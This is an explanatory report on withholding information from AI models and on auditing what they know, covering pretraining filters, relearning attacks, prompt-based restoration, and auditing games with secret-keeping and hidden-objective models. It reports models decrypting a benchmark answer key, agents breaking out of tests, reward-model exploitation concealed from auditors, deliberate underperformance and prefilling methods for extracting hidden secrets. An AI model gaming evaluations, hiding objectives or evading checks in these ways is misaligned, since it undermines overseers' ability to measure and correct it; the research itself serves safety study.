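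Serving many groups is difficult for every design that stores the data in weights. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which gives each access level its own adapter and combines the adapters for the levels a user is allowed to access. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the computation and maintenance this requires grow with the number of roles. Combining adapters can also reduce quality. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters matched GRAM when one was active but generally did worse when several were.

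Most of these methods also suit much larger datasets than the pay policy. FlexOlmo trained each expert on 50 billion tokens, and GRAM's main experiment used about 40 million per topic, nearly 3,000 times the length of the policy. If the company wants a model trained on the policy at all, it could more simply train one adapter and load it only after ordinary software has confirmed that everyone in the conversation may read the policy.

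## Experiments on withholding information from models

If a developer never trains a model on a document, it doesn't later have to switch off a module or make the model unlearn the document. Developers therefore withhold four main kinds of information. They withhold hazardous technical knowledge because it could help a user cause serious harm, and test answers because they would make the model's score meaningless. They withhold details of how a grader awards points because a model that knows them may pursue points instead of doing the task well. They also withhold details of how they check for bad behaviour because a model that knows them may behave well only when it recognises a check.

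Most of the published experiments withhold knowledge of hazardous biology from a model's weights but not from its context. They test whether the model can get that knowledge back through further training or from its context.

### Training a model without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it. The models were otherwise identical, so differences in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

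The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted specialist terms from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats, giving a list of about 6,000. Simple software searched every training document for these terms and approved any with fewer than two. This cleared about 91% of documents.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each contained the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

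Using both stages throughout would have added less than 1% to the training computation. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share discarded there to 5.0%.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark common in unlearning research. Because a model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer, they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. A second test showed the model each option separately and counted the one it gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

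| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General subjects (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Filtered models were close to guessing level when the software scored the options separately, but 9 or 10 points above it on the multiple-choice version. Some of that margin could be test-taking skill, and some could be knowledge from documents the filter missed. The filtered models lost little or nothing on general tests. Most of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from one reading test, and each column is a single model, so the gain may be due to chance.

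The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that got at most about half of the original questions right, and they did not train them as assistants. The results are good evidence that filtering can work, but weaker evidence of how well it would work on a much more capable model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology papers to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject.

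### Finer filters and larger models

Discarding whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and misses unwanted sentences in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In an article about growing vegetables in water, their classifier might flag only a passage about food poisoning. One version replaced flagged tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them.

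Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens did less damage to a model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents, for the same loss of medical ability. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams.

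The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in these experiments. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test compared the predicted effects of mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. The correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it.

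Filtering removed most of the benefit of a larger model, but the filtered models still improved with size. Because a filter can become "more effective" with scale while the filtered model becomes more capable, a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger should look at its absolute score.

### How much training undoes a filter

Filtering matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can train them further. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with a relearning attack, a kind of further training that restores much of what unlearning hides. They trained the models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, the filtered models improved but still performed noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

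They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's hidden states when it processes harmful text. A small amount of training on the papers undid circuit breaking. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid it, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

Later studies used different measures of recovery, so their results are not directly comparable:

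| Study | What the filter removed | Largest model | Result of further training on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Still below the unfiltered model's question scores after 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Removing tokens made recovery take 13 times as much text as after the unlearning method RMU |
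| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Full recovery on two tests, for at most about $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Recovery in predicting medical text after 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million with active suppression |

The last row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which added a second defence to document filtering by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. In the largest model, recovery then took about 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. In the smallest, it took only three times as much, so the method seems to work better as models grow.

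But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what that model trained on. The measure probably also makes recovery look easier than it is, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack, but no better than a model trained with token filtering.

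Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They base this on the paper's own attack, in which one run took about ten hours on a $5-an-hour chip. That attack did not fully restore the missing knowledge, so the estimate is somewhat too low for a complete reversal. However, O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

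They think the real obstacle is collecting good training material, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need, and the papers in the datasets came from a public database. Material on a truly dangerous subject may be harder to assemble. Filtering seems likely to stop people with little skill or data, but not a competent group with enough data.

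This weakness matters much less for a company's secrets. An attacker can retrain a model on virology because papers on virology exist elsewhere. But if a company keeps its pay policy out of training, outsiders can't retrain the model on the policy unless they already have it, in which case they don't need the model to reveal it.

### What developers say they filter

Several developers say they filter hazardous material but give few details. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), says the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. EleutherAI complained that no company had described its methods, how much text it removed or what effect the removal had. Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep training data secret for commercial reasons and because they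 worry about copyright.

Anthropic published its own experiment shortly after *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of recognising weapons-related text and chose a small fine-tuned classifier to scan the training data. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of other abilities. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing, which scores 25%, fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8.

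The experiment also shows that a filter is hard to judge before training. A classifier based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the real data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

Developers of biological models can be more specific about what they withhold, because they can exclude whole categories of organism. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Evo 2's developers trained the genome model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of the open version of the protein model ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data.

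### Giving the knowledge back in the context

Even a perfect filter covers only the weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge from weights can't by itself stop a model from producing forbidden content, because a user can put the knowledge back in the prompt. If M is the original model and M̂ is the model without the knowledge, they expect that for a forbidden question x

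M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that an animal with eyes, ears and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model retains "cat", along with "big" and "striped", which it needs to identify zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could no longer identify zebras.

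Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They apply the argument only to forbidden content and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. The argument's strength depends on what information the model lacks and who can supply it.

- **An access key.** A user who can type the key into the prompt already has it. The argument gives no reason to doubt that withholding the key works.
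- **A pay policy.** The same is true of a user who pastes in the policy. But a retrieval system might supply it to someone who has never seen it, so the owner still needs permission checks.
- **A missing fact in a subject the model otherwise knows.** This is the tiger example, and the argument is strongest here. The user supplies one easily found fact and the model does the difficult reasoning.
- **A skill that needs a lot of background.** The user may not know which background is missing, and there may be too much of it for one prompt.

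*Deep Ignorance* describes a test of models trained on filtered data, using 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, these models did little better than guessing. With the relevant summary in the context, they scored almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

That result confirms the argument for facts but is much weaker evidence about skills. Under the instructions, the questions had to be easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary, so a model needed only to read. A harder test would be to give a filtered model a library and a long task that requires expertise. The papers used in the relearning attack contain about 150 million tokens, 150 times what a one-million-token context can hold. But a model that can search may not need most of that text, because it can look up each missing piece as it goes.

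O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is convincing when the model only repeats what it finds, but less so when it can also select, combine and apply the information better than the user could. Current agents are much better at this than the models in the experiment, so filtering the weights alone probably protects less than it did in 2025.

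Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the papers and then supplied the summary. A company can guard against such an attack only if it keeps the weights private.

### Inferring what no document states

A model may also infer withheld information from the rest of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five unnamed ones, including Paris, which was labelled "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so no single distance revealed much about its location. Each unnamed city had about 5,000 training examples.

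The researchers then asked the model questions such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there. The distances were not in the context, and the model could not reason in writing before it answered. It still did consistently better than a baseline that accounted for lucky guesses. In other tasks, models trained only on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

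GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, which suggests that inference from scattered hints becomes more of a problem as models improve. But the inference was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. The experiment made inference unusually easy by training the models on thousands of examples about a few hidden facts and nothing else. Hints about a real secret would usually be fewer and mixed with unrelated text.

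*Deep Ignorance* gives some contrary evidence. Its filtered models read a great deal of ordinary science but did not reconstruct enough of the missing biology to score well. Those models were small, so a more capable one might do better.

The risk that a model will infer a secret a company has withheld depends on how much the company's other files reveal about it. Other documents don't help a model infer a random access key. But a model trained on lease terminations, staff transfers and quotes from moving companies could conclude that the northern office is closing, even if the company has deleted every document that says so. A filter that looks for the announcement would miss these hints.

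Treutlein and colleagues' results also complicate the argument of *UnUnlearning*. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its context than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on several tasks. Some knowledge may be harder to restore through a prompt than through training. However, they did not let the model reason in writing about the examples, and GPT-4 did better in early trials. A current model that can write code to analyse the distances might do this easily.

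### Keeping test answers out of reach

Benchmark authors often put a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in their files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. The canary can also help show whether this filtering failed, because a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on text containing it. However, that text might not have included the benchmark's answers, and a model that can't complete the string may still have seen them.

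Markers work only if developers search for them and anyone who copies a question into a paper or blog post copies the marker too. They can keep the answers out of the training data, but a model with web access can still find the answers during the test, which puts them in its context.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained withheld answers while being tested on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. According to a summary of Anthropic's post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, most of the leaked answers came from public sources such as papers and blog posts. In two runs, the model suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the protected answers. The Decoder reports that the model obtained all 1,266.

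The effect on the overall score was small. Anthropic's corrected documentation for the model lists 11 questions with unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. After Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions. In the best single-agent version, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong without a rerun.

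The case matters more for future tests than for those three questions. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats it as a threat to the integrity of benchmarks. The encryption could keep readable answers out of training data and search results, but anyone running the benchmark has to be able to decrypt them, and a capable agent with the same access could do so too. It would be safer to keep the answers, like an access key, on a separate system that the model can't reach, and to have that system do the grading.

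### Scoring rules and evaluation methods

Scoring rules are harder to withhold than answers because training can reveal the rules. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Those scores are evidence about the scoring rule, even if the model never sees its text. Treutlein and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that a model could infer a rule this way, though they did not test for it. A rule used only for a final test does not leak through training.

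An agent may also look for the rule directly. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents that broke out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Some researchers also want to remove descriptions of evaluation methods from training data. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for AI systems to deceive or sabotage. O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has described early work on how much discussion of evaluation and control methods appears in common training datasets. The aim is to train models without it.

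It is unclear whether withholding this information would work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is good at removing precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but poor at removing general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Filtering might therefore remove the details of a particular monitoring system, but a tendency to deceive may not depend on documents that describe such details. A model can also recognise a test from the test itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have done, so withholding papers about testing may not stop it from behaving differently when tested.

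### What withholding costs

The unintended losses from filtering are mostly in neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering increased the error on medical questions by 1.27, on biology questions by 0.44 and on general subjects by only 0.03. The loss in biology was about a third as large as the intended loss in medicine. Biologists would notice this loss even though general benchmarks would barely show it.

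A narrow filter avoids some of that damage but may remove too little, as Anthropic's 2.9-point reduction suggests. A broader filter could remove much of the biology and chemistry that make a model useful for developing medicines. Whether a broader filter is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missing knowledge is and how many people need it. A developer could also train a second model on the removed text for verified scientists. It helps here that a filter is easy to reverse, because the developer would not have to start from scratch.

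Filtering can also affect how well a developer controls a model's behaviour on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Models trained on filtered data were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not train one to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

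Safety researchers increasingly use models to design tests, look for flaws in monitoring and review each other's work. Withholding information about evaluations from a model would make it worse at all of these tasks. Researchers could supply the withheld papers in the model's context when needed, much as O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. The identity checks that Wybitul proposes could help determine who gets access.

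This would work best for tasks that depend on a few documents. It would work less well for research that draws on years of background, for the same reason that a user may struggle to restore a missing skill through a prompt. The developer would also have to keep those conversations out of later training data.

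## Tests of whether auditors can discover what a model knows

A company that keeps its pay policy out of a model's training data may have to convince someone else that it did. The model's denial that it knows the policy would be weak evidence. In what they call an auditing game, researchers give a model a secret, train it to conceal the secret, and test whether an auditor who doesn't know the secret can discover it.

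### Three models that deny what they know

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built three kinds of model to test whether auditors can discover what a model knows. Two learned their secret in training, and the third receives it in its context.

- The secret-word model is a version of Gemma 2 9B that plays a guessing game. Its training data includes 300 conversations in which the assistant hints at a word such as "gold" without ever using it.
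- The gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 500 questions about the user's own life, such as how much iron they need. The answers always suit a woman in one version and a man in the other.
- The encoded-instruction model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and a second instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64. This standard encoding makes text look like random characters. The model learned from about 43,000 examples to follow both.

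The researchers added examples of denial to each training set. The gender model, for instance, learned to reply that it can't determine the user's gender. All three models could still use the secrets they denied knowing. On tasks that required the secret, they did about as well as the original model did when given the secret in its prompt.

The auditor, a smaller language model, was given one question, one response and the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored those five guesses for similarity to the true instruction, and the best score counted.

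The experiment with the third model measures only what an auditor can learn from the model's output and internal states. It does not test how hard it is to audit a context, because Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode Base64. Ordinary software decodes Base64 instantly, so anyone with a copy of the prompt could read the instruction.

### Ways around a denial

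The most effective black-box methods have the model complete text that the auditor began. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". This may work because training taught the model to keep the secret only when it writes as the assistant. Both methods need an interface that lets the auditor start the message that the model completes, which many commercial services don't offer.

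The two main white-box methods read the model's hidden states. A transformer normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a middle layer, which gives an intermediate prediction. If "gold" ranks high there but not in the final output, the model may be representing the word and then suppressing it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as references to women. Dozens can be active at once, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

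score = average activation × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 1% of ordinary text gets about 6.6 times the weight of one that is active on half of it. The auditor received either descriptions of the top features or tokens associated with them.

### What the auditor found

The table shows results from direct requests for the secret, which the models usually refused. The first two columns show how often the auditor guessed correctly, and the last shows the similarity score out of 100.

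| What the auditor had besides the question and response | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4 |
| A prefilled answer | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9 |
| A message written as the user | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8 |
| Logit lens | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4 |
| Autoencoder feature descriptions | 1.4% | 87.0% | 26.3 |
| Autoencoder tokens | 2.9% | 60.7% | 42.5 |

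The completion methods almost always revealed the gender and the instruction. The internal methods also beat the baseline in every column, but by much less, and some of the gains on the secret word are within the margin of error.

The success of prefilling also depended heavily on the exact wording. In preliminary tests on the gender model, ten similar openings gave success rates from 44.6% to 88.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. An auditor who tried only the worst opening would have found no evidence of hidden knowledge.

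A test can fail even when the model has the information, as happened with the secret word. Prefilling made the model name a word, but usually the wrong one, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed the specific English word but not the concept. They succeeded much more often when they combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

A control used the same internal readings from the original, untuned model. This time the questions were ordinary, such as a request for a hint. From the hints alone, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time. Logit lens readings from the secret-keeping model raised this to 84.0%, while readings from the untuned model misled the auditor and lowered it to 19.4%. The improvement therefore came from something the secret-keeping model had learned, not from the auditor having more text.

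### Why a refusal may leave no trace

The logit lens raised success at identifying the secret word by 42 percentage points when the model gave hints, but by only 3 when it refused. A model has to represent the word to write a hint about it, but it can refuse a direct question without doing so. The secret is then still in the weights but may not appear in the hidden states. To read a secret from hidden states, an auditor should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret rather than ask for it.

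The first draft of the paper made white-box methods look much better on the secret word. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to their secrets, which biased the models' hidden states towards those secrets even when the secrets were irrelevant. The revised version added ten times as much unrelated chat data, and the advantage disappeared. A company that fine-tunes a model only on its pay policy might leave a similarly obvious trace, but a secret in a large and varied training set probably would not.

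Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later improved on these white-box results by training a language model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The trained model named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that such a model can develop blind spots for particular concepts when it is trained on the hidden states of a secret-keeping model.

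Secrets that researchers plant may also differ from those that models conceal in practice. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they had the information. The most effective methods for extracting it included having the model continue plain text with no chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it to be honest about other subjects. No method eliminated false answers. When choosing test questions, the researchers favored ones that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so facts that a model never reveals may be harder to recover.

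### Finding a hidden objective

An objective is harder to find than a word, because an auditor has to infer it from a pattern of behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked four teams of researchers to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting that system's supposed biases. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team restricted to an API did not.

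Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B in three steps:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases.
3. They had Claude try to make it confess, and trained it to prefer answers that concealed the objective.

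After the third step, prefilling and writing as the user almost never exposed the objective. One sparse autoencoder feature became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

The original game was easier because the training data described the biases openly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents won that game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another process combined the findings of many agents. Interpretability methods and a search of the training data by meaning were both essential. Such a search would probably be less useful against the secret-word model, since its training data never states the word.

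### Broader tests in 2026

*AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or subtle support for Russia's interests. Some learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from sample conversations. All had further training not to confess it. An AI investigator could chat with each model, use one extra tool, and then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

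With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read hidden states did worse overall. Success also depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of document-trained models and 22.2% for the hardest group trained on conversations. This suggests that a company would find it somewhat harder to conceal a policy document from an auditor if it had trained the model on that document.

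Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter that makes a model describe what fine-tuning taught it. Using the adapter, the investigator had a 59% success rate on AuditBench. They report 53% for the next-best method, but the *AuditBench* paper's figure of 58.0% suggests a smaller lead. The adapter also made the replica of Marks and colleagues' model report 16 of its 52 biases, but never its actual secret, which was that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

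Hidden skills are also difficult for auditors to detect. In an earlier auditing game, red-team researchers trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and ten detection methods failed to identify those models reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two of these models and in 15.8% of responses from models that were not underperforming, so a single claim would be weak evidence.

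Confessions are unreliable even without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had no hidden objective, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions. An audit should therefore include innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), auditors caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones, but the three sabotage models had not been trained to conceal their behavior.

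How much a failed audit reveals depends on how often the audit would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Let q be the auditor's initial probability that a model has a secret, and let s be the audit's success rate on models that have one. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after it finds nothing is

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 50%. The best AuditBench tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, so a failure would lower the probability to about 12%. The average success rate on the hardest models was 22.2%, so a failure there would lower the probability only to about 44%. An auditor doesn't normally know which success rate applies.

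The published success rates may partly reflect flaws in the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, and only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. If a model barely learned its secret, an auditor's failure to find it is better evidence of a problem with the benchmark than of a weak audit.

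More access does not always fix these problems. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and adding more layers did not always help the networks detect kinds of lie that were new to them. But *Seamless Deception* (2026) finds that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, and argues that auditors who see only outputs can't reliably check these models.

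### Tracing an answer to training documents

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the source of a suspicious answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens behind the open model OLMo 2 32B in about four and a half seconds. Its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, the tool repeatedly halves the range of entries left to search, which takes about 42 steps.

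The tool finds only exact matches, and its developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A model may also produce a passage without having trained on a copy. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models can still complete some text word for word after every exact copy is removed from their training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated this finding by removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from a model's training data and training the model again. The original study's examples include a list of American presidents with their dates, which a model could put together from other sources, but it could not do this with a random access key.

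Influence functions are meant to find causes as well as matches. They estimate how the model's error on an answer would change if training had left out a given document:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on a text would push each weight, and H corrects for how the error curves as the weights change. A document scores highly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as the answer does. H is too large to compute for a language model, so all practical versions approximate it.

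Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested data attribution methods by fine-tuning models on invented facts whose sources they knew. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found about 90% of the sources. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and when they added irrelevant documents that resembled the question, it found almost none. Plain keyword search did well in every test because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

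One reason for these failures is that a source can be harder to trace when the model has memorized it well. The gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for a fiftieth as much as one predicted with 50% confidence, even if it states the secret. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its most influential tokens, which raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

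In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check by training small models with and without the documents that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, to confirm where the models had learned it. Documents with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites a study of models with up to 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 only 30–55% of the time.

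A search of the training data can miss a secret that the model learned in training. The data may state the secret in other words, in another language or in Base64, or it may contain only hints, as with the secret-word model. The auditor may also have the wrong data, since a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can search its own files but usually not the original developer's. If an exact search of complete records finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that the access key was never there, but much weaker evidence that the rules in a pay policy were never there.

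### What a context log proves

For a secret in the context, a complete log shows what text the model received, when, and on whose behalf. If a prompt that the application sent for Bob at 10:14 contained passages from the pay policy, an auditor can find them in the log and doesn't need to get the model to reveal them.

The operator has to log the final prompt, because a record of searches alone would miss text that came from a tool or a saved memory. Someone also has to read the log carefully. The log would have contained the encoded instruction in Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, but a search for "Polish" would not have found it. The operator keeps the log, so an outside auditor depends on the operator to hand it over intact. Goyal and colleagues point out how restricted such access can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation had three researchers,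 six days and seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

A full log is also another copy of the secret. Logging only each document's identifier and version reduces the risk of exposing it, but the auditor then needs the matching version from the document store to see what the model read.

Even with a complete log, an auditor can't tell whether the model ignored a passage or used it without mentioning it. Cywiński and colleagues cite examples of models exploiting leaked test cases in programming problems without disclosing it. In late 2026, researchers found that the reasoning newer models write before answering is becoming a less complete record of how they reach the answer.

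### Presence, absence and use

| What the auditor wants to establish | Secret in the weights | Secret in the context |
|---|---|---|
| The model had it | Training records, or an output too specific to guess | A log of the final prompt |
| The model did not have it | A search of complete training records, which works best for exact strings; failed questioning is weak evidence | A complete log without it, which covers only the logged calls and says nothing about the weights |
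| The model used it | Retraining without the document and comparing answers; influence scores are a rough substitute | Repeating the call without the document and comparing answers |

Membership inference can add statistical evidence that information is in a model's weights or its context, and a relearning attack can expose information that unlearning only hid, but neither method can prove that information is absent.

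The difference in effort between auditing weights and auditing context is greatest when an auditor has to prove that a model used a piece of information. Sindlinger and colleagues had to train another model for each comparison, which is practical for small research models but not for a commercial one. An auditor with a context log can repeat a call in seconds, if the operator still has the same version of the model. Suppose an assistant told Bob that the overseas bonus is 12%. The auditor repeats the call 20 times with the policy passage and 20 times without it. If the figure appears 19 times with the passage and never without it, the passage almost certainly influenced the answer.

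If the model still gives the figure without the passage, it may have ignored the passage the first time, or it may have used the passage then and got the figure from its weights this time. To tell which, the auditor can change the passage to say 14% and see which number the model gives.

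## Incidents and court cases

In the audit experiments, the researchers planted the secret and could check every guess against it. Someone who extracts text from a commercial model usually has nothing to check it against, and often only the owner can confirm whether it is genuine. Few such cases have become public, and most of those that reached court concern published works, not secrets.

### The document Anthropic trained into Claude

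Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss noticed the model producing fragments of something called a "soul_overview". According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, Weiss then ran several instances of the model and combined their outputs into a document of about 14,000 tokens on the values and conduct Anthropic wanted from Claude.

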